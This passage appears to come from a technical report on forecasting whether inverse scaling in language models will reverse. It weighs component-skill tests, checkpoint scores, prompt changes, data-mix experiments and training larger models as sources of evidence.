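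Testing component skills is usually the best way to start, because it requires only new questions for existing models. For example, if larger models are starting to respond differently when a question contains "not", overall accuracy on negated questions may soon start to rise. Choosing the right components is difficult, and a forecaster who finds no improvement may have tested the wrong skill. Some skills also appear so suddenly that they can't be predicted from smaller models' results.

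Testing checkpoints also takes little extra compute if the developer saved them. Their scores show whether the largest model has already passed its lowest point, which its final score alone can't show. An upturn counts as evidence only if it exceeds the ordinary variation between checkpoints, and it is more convincing if smaller models trained on the same data start improving at a similar loss. If researchers can look inside the network, they can also check whether the model is moving from one strategy to another.

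Changing the prompt is also easy, but the PaLM results suggest giving it little weight when forecasting the effect of scale. Between 8 and 62 billion parameters, the effect of adding a solved example to the prompt became more favourable on 5 of the 7 tasks that later stopped showing inverse scaling and on 2 of the 4 that still showed it. This shift is slightly better evidence than whether the example helped at all, but it rests on very few tasks. Prompt changes are more useful for deciding whether a dip matters in practice. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, asking for short answers recovered much of the performance the large models had lost on the selected problems, so users could get some of the benefit without waiting for a new model.

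Changing the data mix takes more compute because it requires further training, but it tests a cause directly. The researcher can train several small models with different shares of the relevant examples and see where each curve turns. A strong response, like the one in the GPT-2 experiments on negation, suggests that the models have enough capacity for the skill but have seen too few examples of it. Whether scale alone will end the dip then depends on how often such examples occur in the developer's planned training data. The developer can also use the result to end the dip without a larger model. Because the new data change the relation between loss and skill, the researcher has to compare these models with each other and not with the original family.

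Training a larger model is the most expensive option and the only one that tests the forecast itself. If models with equal loss have equal skill, training an existing model for longer on the same kind of text could replace part of the increase in size. Comparing a larger model with a longer-trained one at the same loss would also test that assumption. How large the new model should be depends on the question. A model slightly larger than its predecessors costs less and may show the start of an upturn, which would provide the nearby data needed to fit a curve. If that model scores lower again, the dip has lasted over a slightly longer range, and the forecast should fall only a little. A much larger model leaves a gap in sizes where the upturn could begin anywhere, but it is more likely to show whether performance returns to its earlier level.
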